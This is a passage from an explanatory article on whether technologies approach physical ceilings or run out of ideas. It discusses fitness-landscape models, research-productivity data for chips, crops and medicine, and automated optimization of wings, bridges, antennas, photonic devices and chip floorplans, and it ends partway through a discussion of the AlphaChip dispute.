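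*Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (Levinthal, 1997) applies the same kind of model to organizations, whose parts might include how a firm sells, hires and sets pay. An organization's form at its founding influences which peak it finds, and so has a lasting effect on its later form. When the environment changes, organizations with many interacting parts often fail, and those that survive have usually changed many parts at once. Organizations with few interactions can adapt step by step. These results come from simulations, but they could help explain why firms with the same technology might reach apparent limits at different levels of performance, as Christensen found among disk drive makers.

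### Evidence from patents

Nobody can map the landscape of a real product, because that would require building and testing every possible design. In 2001 Lee Fleming and Olav Sorenson looked for indirect evidence in about 17,000 US patents granted in May and June 1990. They treated the technical subclasses the patent office assigns to each invention as its components, and took the number of later patents citing it as a sign of its usefulness.

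To measure interdependence, they looked at how easily inventors had combined each subclass with others in the past:

ease of combination = number of other subclasses combined with it before / number of earlier patents in it

interdependence = number of subclasses on the patent / sum of their ease scores

If 100 earlier patents combined a subclass with 80 other subclasses, its ease score is 0.8. If they combined it with only 20, the score is 0.2. A patent with two subclasses that each score 0.8 has an interdependence of 1.25, and one with two that each score 0.2 has an interdependence of 5.

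Fleming and Sorenson found that citations rose with interdependence up to an intermediate level and then fell. Kauffman's climbers likewise did best with a few interactions and worse with many. Fleming and Sorenson also concluded that invention differs from biological evolution in important ways, because inventors don't search blindly.

The measures are open to several objections. Inventors may rarely combine two technologies because nobody wants the result, even if combining them would be easy. Citations to a patent don't show that the invention works better than its rivals, and patent examiners add many of those citations. Failed designs seldom become patents, so the data omit most designs that perform poorly. The study supports the idea that interactions make invention harder, but it can't show that any particular technology is at a local optimum.

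A separate study by Fleming, summarised in AcaWiki's *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, found that inventions were less useful, again measured by citations, the more often inventors had already used the same combination of components. Fishing-out would produce this result even on a smooth landscape.

A broader objection to landscape models is that their search for better designs soon stops for good, while real firms routinely keep improving their products. This may be because many design changes leave performance the same. A firm can keep making such changes until it reaches a design that a further change would improve.

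### Making the landscape smoother

Engineers can reduce interactions through modular design. They group parts that strongly affect each other into modules, and fix the interfaces between modules so that teams can work on each module separately. They can use a design structure matrix, a grid that marks which components a change to each component affects. McNerney and colleagues reproduce one for a car's brake system with 13 components.

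Twelve parts with two versions each allow 4,096 designs. If engineers can split them into three independent modules of four parts, each module has only 16 possible designs, and 48 tests are enough to find the best design for each module.

Fixed interfaces between modules rule out some designs that would perform better as a whole. Builders can put separate fuel tanks inside an aircraft's wing, which lets one team change the tanks without touching the wing. Most airliners instead use the sealed structure of the wing as the tank, which saves weight but means that a change to the wing may also affect the fuel system. Similarly, chip designers save enormous effort by building logic circuits from standard cells, but they can often make a critical circuit faster or smaller by laying it out transistor by transistor. If engineers divide a product between parts that interact strongly, they can optimize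 every module and still end up at a poor local optimum for the whole product.

Simulation makes each test cheaper without changing the landscape. An engineer who can test thousands of designs on a computer can try long jumps even though most of them fail. But a simulation omits some of the physics, so the best simulated design may perform worse than expected once someone builds it.

Theory helps most when engineers can use it to work out which parts to change together. Dennard's rules covered all of a transistor's dimensions and its voltage, so engineers could change them all at once without trying the combinations in between. But following the rules kept engineers within one family of designs, and the rules stopped being a useful guide once the voltage stopped falling.

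### When even the nearest peak is out of reach

In 2019 Artem Kaznatcheev, then a doctoral student at Oxford, showed that on some landscapes, unlike those discussed so far, the time a climber needs to find even a local peak grows faster than any fixed power of the number of parts. The proof assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that a certain class of search problems has no fast solution. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares such a landscape to a maze. A population or a firm could keep improving indefinitely without reaching any peak.

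A landscape of this kind doesn't have to be rugged. One that Victor Klee and George Minty published in 1972 has only one peak, but one uphill route visits every design on the way to it. With 50 parts, that route takes about 10¹⁵ steps, or 36 million years at one step per second. Always taking the steepest step avoids the long route and reaches the peak easily. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) construct landscapes where even that strategy fails, because every uphill route from a particular starting design is exponentially long, although each part interacts with only a few others.

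Other results show which patterns of interaction guarantee a short climb. *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints* (Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons, 2019) proves that climbs stay short if parts interact only in pairs and their links form a tree, with no loops. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (Kaznatcheev, 2026) considers products in which every interaction involves at least one of a few central parts, so the other parts don't affect each other once the central ones are fixed. The table applies these results to 100 parts with two versions each.

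| Interactions | Steps to reach a peak |
|---|---|
| None | At most 100 |
| Pairs of parts linked in a tree | At most 5,050, by any uphill route |
| All through 3 central parts | At most 6,272, taking the steepest step each time |
| All through 30 central parts | At least 5 billion, from the worst start on the worst landscape |

The last row is a worst case, and there are good reasons to doubt that it describes turbines or chips. Theorists choose the starting design and every interaction in these landscapes to make the climb as long as possible, but a turbine's physics isn't chosen that way. Kaznatcheev notes that local search often works well in practice, and leaves open whether real problems have the simple structure that would explain this success.

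Engineers also have options that the theorems rule out. They can change several parts together or accept a temporary loss of performance, and methods that aren't restricted to uphill steps can solve Kaznatcheev and Volgering's landscapes efficiently. The theorems concern choices between separate versions, but many quantities in a turbine, such as blade angles and cooling flows, vary continuously. A manufacturer also doesn't need to reach an exact peak, because it will stop once the next improvement costs more to find than it is worth.

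## Physical ceilings or used-up ideas: telling the two apart

Engineers can run short of good ideas long before they reach a physical ceiling, so a slowdown alone doesn't show which of the two caused it. Progress could also slow because researchers have to learn more than their predecessors did before they can add anything new. To tell these causes apart, one can look at technologies that are still far below their ceilings, and at what happens when a successor technology arrives.

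### What each cause would look like

If a nearby ceiling is the only cause of slowing progress, research productivity depends on the remaining headroom, so it should have fallen little in a technology still far below its ceiling. A successor with a much higher ceiling should bring research productivity back close to its original level until the successor nears its own ceiling.

Under fishing-out, research productivity falls as engineers search through the available designs, even when performance is far from the physical ceiling. A successor technology also helps in this case, because it offers designs that nobody has tried. But the gains shrink again once engineers have taken the best of those designs, no matter how far the successor is from its own ceiling.

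The economist Benjamin Jones described the third cause in 2009 and called it the burden of knowledge. As a field advances, newcomers have to learn more to reach its frontier. They can train for longer or specialise more narrowly, but narrow specialists need larger teams. Jones found that inventors were getting older by the time of their first patent and that research teams were growing. However, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) note in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that he used a model to link these trends to economic growth and did not show the link in data.

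Longer training has only a modest effect by itself. If researchers start work at 30 instead of 25 and retire at 65, their careers shrink from 40 years to 35, a loss of one eighth. Larger teams could matter much more. If a project that once took one engineer now takes five specialists, research productivity on that project falls to one fifth. A successor technology relieves the burden only if researchers can skip the old knowledge. LED makers could ignore most of what their predecessors knew about tungsten, but they had to master semiconductor physics.

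### Crops, medicine and firms

Bloom and colleagues also compared the growth of American crop yields with spending on research meant to raise them, again converted into the number of graduates the money could have hired. They first counted only research on the plants themselves, such as cross-breeding and genetic modification, then repeated the comparison after adding research on crop protection, such as pesticides.

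| Crop, 1969–2009 | Rise in effort, plants only | Fall in research productivity, plants only | Rise in effort, with crop protection | Fall in research productivity, with crop protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 23-fold | 52-fold | 5.3-fold | 12-fold |
| Soybeans | 23-fold | 19-fold | 7.3-fold | 5.8-fold |
| Wheat | 6.1-fold | 12-fold | 2.0-fold | 3.8-fold |
| Cotton | 11-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold |

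The two counts differ widely because they include different research, and by the broader count cotton research became more productive. Some of the decline in research productivity for the other crops may also have little to do with used-up ideas, because pests and plant diseases evolve and part of the research only keeps yields from falling.

The number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year showed little trend between 1970 and 2015, while research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, then recovered somewhat, for an overall fall of fivefold.

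Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates, and measured research effort by the number of clinical trials. By these measures, research productivity fell about fivefold for cancer as a whole, 23-fold for breast cancer and 25-fold for heart disease. When they counted all published papers instead of trials, the fall for cancer as a whole was only 1.2-fold. Both counts are rough measures of effort, since researchers may now publish more papers for the same amount of work.

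Cancer research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Each trial saved more than eight years of life per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. If used-up ideas were the only cause, productivity would have fallen from the start. The early rise looks more like Foster's account, in which researchers spend the first years learning the basics.

Bloom and colleagues compared firms' research spending with their sales growth. Research productivity fell ninefold on average among 469 listed American firms that they could follow for three decades, and 40-fold among 149 that they could follow for four. It rose at about one in seven firms in the four-decade sample. These figures are weak evidence about the limits of technology, because sales grow for many reasons, young firms usually grow faster in percentage terms than old ones, and some research may mainly defend a firm's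 market position.

### How far corn is from its limit

Crop yields are a useful test because one can estimate their physical ceiling from sunlight. Corn, which uses the more efficient of the two main types of photosynthesis, can turn at most about 6% of the energy in sunlight into plant matter. A field in the American Midwest receives roughly 2,400 megajoules per square metre over a 120-day season, so corn there could store at most about 144 megajoules per square metre. If half of that goes into the grain, which holds about 18 megajoules per dry kilogram, the field would yield 4 kilograms of dry grain per square metre. That is about 750 bushels per acre at the moisture content at which farmers sell corn.

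This figure is rough, but the best harvests suggest it is reasonable. The winner of the American corn growers' contest in 2023 harvested about 624 bushels per acre under very favourable conditions. The national average in recent years has been around 180.

Corn yields rose from about 75 bushels per planted acre in 1969 to about 150 in 2009, or from 10% to 20% of the estimated ceiling. On a logistic curve, moving that much closer to the ceiling would have reduced research productivity from 90% of its original level to 80%, a fall of about one ninth. Bloom and colleagues give two estimates of how much research productivity fell, and the smaller is a 12-fold fall.

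The practical ceiling on ordinary farms, with ordinary soil and rain, is much lower than 750 bushels and would explain more of the decline. To explain all of it, the ceiling L would have to satisfy

1 − 75/L = 12 × (1 − 150/L)

which gives about 157 bushels per planted acre. American farms have since passed that level, so a ceiling can't be the main cause, at least if yields follow a logistic curve. The calculation doesn't show whether breeders have used up the easy improvements or need more people to find each one.

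### A 41-fold fall across the economy

Individual technologies may stop improving while the economy as a whole keeps finding new ones, as when each type of lamp levelled off and another replaced it. Bloom and colleagues tested this using total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. In principle, it rises with any useful technology, old or new.

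Research effort in the United States has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth in total factor productivity has slowed somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. The rise in effort accounts for a factor of 23, and slower growth accounts for the remaining factor of less than two.

If ceilings on individual technologies were the only problem, and successors were as easy to find as before, this figure should have stayed level. It did not, so either successors have also become harder to find or something other than technology has held back growth.

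There is good reason to suspect the latter, because total factor productivity is a poor measure of technology. In an OECD essay, *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, Clancy (2023) cites work that attributes much of the American slowdown since 2000 to higher spending on services and to fewer people moving for work. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) point out that total factor productivity in Italy has been flat since 1970, although income per person has doubled. They find it absurd to conclude that Italian technology has stood still.

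But measurement error would have to be extreme to explain a 41-fold fall in research productivity. If research productivity had stayed constant, the economy's productivity would now be growing 41 times as fast as measured, or 41% a year if measured growth is 1%.

Bloom and colleagues also estimate how steeply returns diminish in each case by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves. The ratio is 0.2 for chips, 3.4 for the economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn. At 0.2, each doubling of performance takes only a little more research than the one before, while at 3.4 it takes about ten times as much. By this measure, chips have the mildest diminishing returns of any case in the study. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so fast and achieved so many doublings with it.

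### Is percentage growth a fair yardstick?

Most of these results measure progress in percentages, and several critics object to that. The economist Brad DeLong (2017), in *Must-Read*, commented on an early draft that put the rise in chip research at 25-fold instead of 18-fold. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, to some 32 million times its starting level. The next doubling would therefore add about 32 million times as many transistors as the first, and DeLong did not find it surprising that this would take 25 times as many researchers.

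Guzey and colleagues calculated how much the choice of unit matters. The yearly increase in transistors per chip was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971, and there were 18 times as many researchers. Research productivity therefore rose about 64,000-fold when measured by the number of transistors added, but fell 18-fold when measured by percentage growth.

Clancy uses corn to make a similar point. Between 1980 and 2008, American yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre a year, from roughly 100 to 150, while agricultural research as a whole stayed about constant. Percentage growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0% a year, so research productivity fell by a third when measured in percentage growth but didn't fall when measured in bushels. But this result depends on which research one counts. By Bloom and colleagues' count, research aimed specifically at corn yields rose at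 least fivefold between 1969 and 2009. If so, each extra bushel also took about five times as much research as before, and research productivity fell by both measures.

Bloom and colleagues replied to Guzey and colleagues that ideas have no natural unit. They measure progress in percentages because exponential growth has raised living standards for more than a century. They argue that where research grows exponentially but progress is only linear, percentage growth is clearly getting harder to achieve. They were less consistent with medicine, where they measured progress in years of life saved because life expectancy tends to rise linearly.

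The blog Nintil draws a different lesson from the same data. Its author repeated the chip calculation for 1995 to 2015 using only TSMC and chip equipment makers, and still found that research effort had risen eightfold. He concluded that no plausible choice of firms would make research productivity constant, but that economists may have been wrong to expect it to be constant.

The choice of measure matters less for judging whether a ceiling is near, because research productivity falls by both measures close to a ceiling. On a logistic curve, absolute gains shrink only after the midpoint, so the 64,000-fold rise for chips fits a technology still well below the midpoint. Corn research became less productive even when measured in bushels. On a logistic curve, that would mean yields had passed the midpoint, but the sunlight calculation puts them at only a fifth of the physical ceiling.

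### Counting ideas through patents

Bloom and colleagues infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues tried to separate a shortage of ideas from other causes of slow growth by counting patents. They matched American patents to almost all private firms in the United States and found that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose about 1.5-fold between 1977 and the 2010s.

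The same dollar also produced more patents that other firms later cited, and more "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Patents per dollar fell only among publicly traded firms, which many earlier studies had relied on.

Research spending also became more effective within individual firms. When a firm raised its spending by 10%, it typically obtained about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more in the 2010s. The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. Between 1977 and 1982, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's typically had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. But the part of firms' growth that their own patents don't account for has declined since the 1990s. Fort and colleagues suggest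 that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas.

These results count against the simplest version of fishing-out. Kortum's model implies that patents per unit of research fall as past research accumulates, and Fort and colleagues find the reverse. But the model assumes that the patent office's standards never change and that researchers keep trying to improve the same products, and neither assumption holds over four decades.

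The move to new fields is especially important for mature technologies. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents fell from 73% in the 1970s to 12% in the 2010s, while the share from information industries such as software and telecommunications rose to 37%. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged during the personal-computer and internet boom, then fell back. Patents per dollar could have risen overall because research moved to new fields, even if each field became harder as it matured. The surge and decline are consistent with fishing-out after a successor technology arrives, but also with a burden of knowledge that grows with each new field.

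Patents also have limits as a measure of ideas. A patent shows that an examiner considered an invention new, and it records the date, owner and technical field, but not how much the invention improved performance. Ten patented improvements in turbine cooling might together raise efficiency by less than a single one did decades earlier. Firms also keep many inventions secret, and they take out some patents mainly to obstruct competitors. Citations and breakthrough scores help to identify influential patents, but they don't measure performance gains either, such as an increase in lumens per watt.

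### When rivals make an improvement obsolete

A firm can gain less from its research even when its engineers find ideas as easily as before. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) used census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that the return on an extra dollar of research had risen sharply. They also concluded that research results were becoming obsolete faster because rivals' research had become more effective too.

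Suppose that each year a firm adds 10 units of useful research to its stock and loses 10% of the stock to obsolescence. The stock settles at 100 units, where the annual loss equals the addition. If obsolescence rises to 20% a year, the same effort supports only 50 units. While the stock shrinks, the firm's productivity grows more slowly, even though its researchers are just as inventive as before.

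An essay in the magazine Asterisk blames markets more generally. It cites research that found individual firms' productivity kept growing at its earlier rate, but less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones.

Competition and weak sales could account for slow growth in firms or in the economy, but they don't explain a slowdown in a technology's best recorded performance. If a more efficient lamp displaces last year's model, the older model's maker loses sales while the record for lighting efficiency rises. A turbine that sells badly can still hold the efficiency record. Measurements of the technology itself are therefore better evidence about ceilings than sales or total factor productivity.

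### Lamps, turbines, chips and links compared

If a ceiling were the only cause of falling research productivity, productivity should have fallen by a factor of 1/(1 − s) by the time a technology on a logistic curve reached a share s of its ceiling. The table uses the ceilings from the earlier sections.

| Technology | Share of ceiling reached | Fall expected from the ceiling alone | Measured fall | Effect of new principles |
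|---|---|---|---|---|
| LED with phosphor | 94% of the design's practical ceiling | 17-fold | Unknown | Each new type of lamp raised the limit |
| Any white lamp | 57% of a lossless lamp | 2.3-fold | Unknown | None can pass the limit set by the eye |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine | 83% of the ceiling for its temperatures | 6-fold | Unknown | Adding steam brought a large gain |
| Chip, by density | At most 10% | At most 1.1-fold | 18-fold, 1971–2014 | New transistor shapes each helped once |
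| Single link at 20 dB, with a code 1 dB short of the limit | 95% of Shannon's limit | About 20-fold | Unknown | More paths and bandwidth raised capacity |

Chips are the only one of these technologies with a long record of research effort, and a ceiling on density explains almost none of the fall in their research productivity. The ceilings for the others are close enough to cause a severe slowdown, so physics is a plausible explanation. But without figures for research effort, nobody can check whether research productivity fell by the expected amount. If turbine research productivity fell 50-fold, for instance, a ceiling would explain only part of the decline, whereas if it hardly fell, progress must have slowed mainly because manufacturers did less research.

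Whether a ceiling or fishing-out had slowed progress in lamps, it should speed up when engineers switch to a new operating principle, so the arrival of successors can't distinguish the two explanations. Telling them apart requires knowing whether research on LEDs became less productive early on, while they were still far below their ceiling. LEDs improved greatly in those years, but research spending also grew, and efficacy figures alone don't show how much each improvement cost.

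For chips, it is unclear whether the fall came from fishing-out or the burden of knowledge. Bloom and colleagues base their measure of effort on total research spending, so it rises both when engineers need more attempts to find an improvement and when each attempt needs a larger team. Separating the two would require data on how many designs chipmakers tried for each improvement and how many people worked on each design.

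Even with such records, it would be hard to separate the effects of physics completely from those of used-up ideas. A law of physics can rule out the best ideas long before a technology nears its ceiling, as the 60-millivolt limit did for chips.

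## What automated optimization finds in wings, structures and antennas

Engineers can now use a computer to test thousands of variants of a product that people have refined for decades. If the search finds large improvements with the same materials and operating principle, human engineers must have missed good designs. If it finds only small improvements, the product may be close to its practical ceiling.

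### How a computer improves a design

An engineer first describes the design with numbers called parameters, such as the heights of points on a wing. A simulator calculates how the design would behave, and an objective reduces that behaviour to one score, such as drag. Constraints exclude unusable designs, such as wings that produce too little lift. A search program then repeatedly changes the parameters and reruns the simulator.

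Angeris, Vučković and Boyd (2020), in *Heuristic Methods and Performance Bounds for Photonic Design*, write the problem as

minimize f(z), subject to A(θ)·z = b

θ stands for the parameters, and z for the physical field, such as the electric field of light at every point in a device. A contains the physical law, which depends on the design, b is the source of the light, and f is the score. Solving the equation for z is one simulation. Finding the best θ is much harder, and no known method does it quickly in every case.

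Evolutionary search makes random changes to a set of designs and keeps the best. It needs only their scores, but it needs a great many of them. Gradient search calculates how the score responds to each parameter, then adjusts all the parameters together. The obvious way to get these responses is to change one parameter at a time, so a wing with 720 parameters would need 720 extra simulations per step. The adjoint method replaces them with a single extra calculation:

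Aᵀ·λ = ∂f/∂z

∂f/∂θᵢ = −λᵀ·(∂A/∂θᵢ)·z

The first line gives λ, which measures how much a small disturbance at each point would change the score. The second line multiplies by λ to give the effect of any parameter without another simulation.

### A wing that experts had already refined

*Aerodynamic Shape Optimization Investigations of the Common Research Model Wing Benchmark* (Lyu, Kenway and Martins, 2015) applied this method to the wing of a test aircraft about the size of a Boeing 777. The program could move 720 control points up or down, but it had to keep the lift constant and could not reduce the wing's volume. Drag fell by 8.5%, from 199.7 to 182.8 counts (one count is a drag coefficient of 0.0001). The search took about 60 hours on up to 1,248 processors.

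Optimization eliminated the shock wave that the original wing produced at cruising speed. It also brought the distribution of lift along the span close to the theoretical optimum for a flat wing. The wing's outline seen from above was fixed, so the program could not reduce drag further by lengthening the wing.

Lyu and colleagues also started searches from three randomly deformed wings. All the searches ended within 0.1 counts of each other, with almost the same shape. The landscape therefore seems to be a smooth bowl with a slightly uneven bottom, unlike the rugged ones described earlier, so a better search over the same parameters would probably gain almost nothing. Adding parameters wouldn't help much either. Going from 18 to 192 saved 4.8 counts, but increasing them to 720 saved only another 0.6.

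The 8.5% figure overstates what an airline would gain. Experienced aerodynamicists designed the original wing to work with a fuselage, which the test left out. They also gave it some features to make it more interesting for research and to protect commercial secrets. With 100 drag counts added for the fuselage, tail and engine housings, the saving at the design condition shrinks to 5.6%. The aircraft's best value of speed times lift divided by drag, a measure of its range, rises by only 4%.

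The program was optimizing for a single speed and lift, so it also gave the outer wing sharp leading edges, which perform badly in other conditions, and made the tips so thin that a real wing would need a much heavier structure. When Lyu and colleagues didn't allow any part of the wing to become thinner, drag was five counts higher, which cancelled nearly a third of the saving. When they optimized for five flight conditions together, drag at the main condition rose by about two counts, but the wing performed better at the others.

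Gains can shrink further when the simulation includes more physics. In *Aerostructural Wing Shape Optimization assisted by Algorithmic Differentiation* (2020), drag on a similar wing fell by 9.13% when the simulation treated the wing as rigid, but by only 3.84% when it let the wing bend. Both simulations ignored the air's viscosity. Lyu and colleagues found that optimizing with such models tends to produce shapes from which real air would separate. In *Buffet-Onset Constraint Formulation for Aerodynamic Shape Optimization*, Kenway and Martins note that optimized wings remain prone to buffet, a shaking caused by separated flow, unless the engineer adds a constraint against it.

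### Lighter wings and bridges

Aage and colleagues (2017), in *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design*, optimized the structure inside an airliner's wing. They divided the space into about a billion small blocks and used a program to determine which to fill with material. They estimate that the result is 2–5% lighter than current wings, which would save 40 to 200 tonnes of fuel per aircraft per year. But Aage told Cosmos, in *Looking to improve aeroplanes, computer designs bird wing*, that the wing "would be very hard to construct with current technologies", so a version that a factory could build might save less.

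Researchers using related methods found far more room for improvement in suspension bridges. In *Closing the gap towards super-long suspension bridges using computational morphogenesis* (2020), Baandrup, Sigmund and colleagues redesigned the girder that carries the road and estimate that it could be more than 28% lighter and still be practical to manufacture. Nobody has yet built a bridge to test this.

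Suspension bridges are an old technology, but their girders had hardly changed in 60 years, and civil engineers rarely use this kind of optimization. A product's age is therefore a poor guide to how thoroughly engineers have searched for better designs. Airlines pay for excess weight on every flight, so aircraft makers always have a reason to reduce it. Girder weight limits bridges mainly at spans beyond about 3 kilometres, which no one has yet built.

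### Antennas and radio circuits

Intuition helps engineers less with antennas, because a small bend in a wire can change how it radiates in every direction. For NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites, Hornby, Lohn and Linden used two evolutionary programs, one that represented an antenna as a branching set of building instructions and another that represented it as a list of numbers. The team built the best antenna from each, and both outperformed one that the mission's contractor had designed by hand.

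The satellites' planned orbit then changed, which changed the antenna requirements. Lohn, Hornby and Linden report in *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* that the team had to adjust little more than the scoring formula, and within a month it had designed, built and tested two new antennas. One of these designs flew in 2006 and was the first computer-evolved hardware in space. It took about three person-months to design and build, compared with about five for the conventional antenna. The search saved labour as well as improving performance, but one contractor's antenna is weak evidence of what the best human designers could have done.

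Radio chips for very high frequencies present a similar problem, because the shape of the metal on the chip affects how signals travel. Engineers usually start from a small set of familiar shapes. A team led from Princeton instead trained a neural network to predict how metal patterns would behave (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*). The network is much faster than a full simulation, so an evolutionary search can try many more patterns. The team manufactured a handful of the designs, and they worked.

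Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the Princeton group, has since claimed that its prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) reports algorithm-designed transmitter amplifiers with efficiencies above 30%, and a receiver amplifier that outperforms conventional designs. Both sets of claims come from the universities that did the work. Whether 30% is a good efficiency depends on the amplifier's frequency and output power.

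### Calculating what no design can exceed

Photonic devices, which guide and shape light, allow a stricter test. Computers have designed chips that separate three wavelengths in a tiny space, and parts for a laser-driven particle accelerator that fits on a chip. Angeris and colleagues doubt that a person could design an accelerator of the same size and efficiency by hand. Researchers can also calculate performance bounds that no design can exceed under stated conditions.

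A simple bound needs only the conservation of energy. Suppose an object responds to a light wave with strength p. The power it takes from the wave is proportional to p, while the power it turns into heat is proportional to p². The heat can't exceed the power taken, so

a·p² ≤ b·p, and therefore power taken = b·p ≤ b²/a

The constant a depends on the material and b on the wave. For a given volume of material, neither depends on the object's shape, so the limit applies to every shape. Miller and Monticone (2026) show in *Fundamental limits in photonics and electromagnetics* that gold rods of suitable proportions reach a limit of this kind across a wide range of wavelengths. The same amount of gold could not absorb more at those wavelengths in any other shape, so further improvement would require a different material.

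Other bounds require a computer. The program applies energy conservation separately to each small part of the device, which gives equations containing products of field values at different points. It then treats each product as a separate unknown and drops most of the conditions that link the products. A computer can reliably find the best solution to this simplified problem. Because the simplified problem allows every real design as well as some impossible ones, no real device can score better than that solution.

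In their 2020 review, Angeris and colleagues computed such bounds for two devices and found that the computer's designs were nearly optimal. Miller and Monticone describe a patterned object that makes a nearby light source emit more strongly. Bounds that applied energy conservation only to the whole object were more than ten times higher than bounds that also applied it to the parts. The best designs came close to the tighter bounds, and some matched them. An engineer who knew only the looser bounds would have wrongly concluded that performance could still improve about tenfold.

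A large gap between a design and its bound can therefore mean either that better designs exist or that the bound is too loose. Miller and Monticone expect bounds to show that some applications are already near their limits while others could improve by orders of magnitude. Computing a tight bound is also slow. With standard methods, a problem with ten times as many unknowns takes roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as long, which makes tight bounds infeasible to compute for many practical devices.

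Most of these bounds apply only to devices that don't amplify light and whose properties stay constant over time. The computed bounds also rely on the equations for light being linear in most materials. The equations for airflow are nonlinear, so nobody has a comparable bound for the airliner wing. The agreement between searches from different starting points suggests, but doesn't prove, that the wing is close to the best for its parameters.

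### Choosing what to compare with

Even with a known bound, researchers can disagree about how well a device performs. In *Inconsistencies of metalens performance and comparison with conventional diffractive optics*, Menon and Sensale-Rodriguez (2024) examined metalenses, which are flat lenses covered with structures smaller than a wavelength. They could calculate a bound for six published lenses, and the reported efficiencies of five were above it. They attribute this to how efficiency was measured. Efficiency should be the share of light that reaches the focal spot, but some teams measured it over a much larger area and so probably counted stray light as well.

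One lens had an efficiency of 84% in simulation but 60% when measured, although the measurement covered a larger area and should have caught more light. In *On "Inconsistencies of metalens performance and comparison with conventional diffractive optics"*, Arbabi and Faraon (2024), whose lenses were among those criticised, defend their results and dispute how the critics applied the bound. The bound covers only lenses assembled from standard cells, so a lens designed as a whole could exceed it. Menon has a financial interest in a company that sells flat lenses.

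Menon and Sensale-Rodriguez also want researchers to compare metalenses with conventional flat lenses optimized for the same task. Without such a comparison, a gain may come from the optimization effort rather than from the new type of lens. The same problem affects *Large-scale data-driven inverse EM design based on metacircuit-embedded surface* (2026), which describes patterned surfaces that filter or absorb radio waves. The team set out to beat published figures, and one of its filters reached a bandwidth of 54%, but the designers of the earlier filters may have cared more about size or cost than bandwidth.

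Shared test problems would make such comparisons fairer. Angeris and colleagues called for them in photonics in 2020, and *invrs-gym* (2024) now provides a set. In aerodynamics, Lyu and colleagues published their wing for the same purpose, and *ShapeBench* (2026) proposes a broader standard. But test problems can't correct for unpublished failures. A team that makes twenty chips and reports only the best three will make its method look more reliable than it is.

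The table shows how the main cases compare.

| Design | Compared with | Gain | Built and tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner wing shape | Expert design, without its fuselage | 8.5% less drag | No |
| Airliner wing structure | Current wings | 2–5% less mass | No |
| Suspension-bridge girder | Design little changed in 60 years | Over 28% less weight | No |
| Satellite antenna | One contractor's design | Better performance | Yes, flown in 2006 |
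| High-frequency radio chips | Earlier silicon circuits | Better, according to the designers | Yes |

These results broadly fit the idea that automated search improves designs little where engineers have already searched hard, and more where they have not. The bridge is the clearest example of a large gain, and suggests that past search effort matters more than age. The evidence for large gains where engineers have weak intuition is thinner, because the antenna and chip comparisons rest on one contractor's work and the designers' own claims.

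In photonics, automated designs often easily beat hand-made ones, but some are already close to their performance bounds, so a large gain over human designs doesn't mean another will follow. A more capable designer could do much better on devices near their bounds only by changing something the bound assumes is fixed, such as the device's material or size.

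## What automated optimization finds in chips and code

Chip layouts and computer programs suit automated search better than wings or antennas do, because engineers can score them without building anything. Design software estimates a circuit's area, speed and power before manufacture, and a computer can run a program and time it. Experts have tuned some chips and programs for decades and barely touched others, so comparing them also shows how much the gain from a search depends on how well tuned the starting design already was.

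### Arranging the blocks on a chip

A chip contains large ready-made blocks called macros, many of them memory, and up to millions of standard cells. In floorplanning, engineers decide where the macros go before software fits the cells around them. A poor floorplan lengthens the wires, which slows signals and wastes power, or crowds too many wires into one area.

A Google team presented an automated approach, later named AlphaChip, in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). AlphaChip divides the chip into a grid, and a neural network places the macros on it one at a time. Once they are all in place, a simpler program positions the standard cells in clusters and calculates a score. With the weights used in later tests, this is

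score = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

where lower is better. Training makes the network more likely to repeat choices that led to low scores. Because the score comes only after the last macro, the network needs a great many attempts to learn which choices helped, a weakness that *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) also points out.

In a 2021 *Nature* paper, the Google team claimed that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce chip layouts that matched or beat those of human experts on power, performance and area. The team said the best alternatives needed experts and several weeks for each of the dozens of blocks in a chip.

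### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics argued that older methods, such as simulated annealing, did better than AlphaChip. Simulated annealing starts from a complete layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every improvement and, early in the search, many changes that worsen the layout, which helps it escape local optima. A 2022 study inside Google reported that well-implemented annealing outperformed AlphaChip.

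*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised) reports the most detailed outside test, which used three circuits, each in three manufacturing processes. Annealing scored best in six of the nine cases and AlphaChip in the other three. On the two larger circuits, human experts beat AlphaChip in five of six cases on the measures that *Nature* had reported. The table gives the results for one of these cases, a processor called BlackParrot in a 45-nanometre process.

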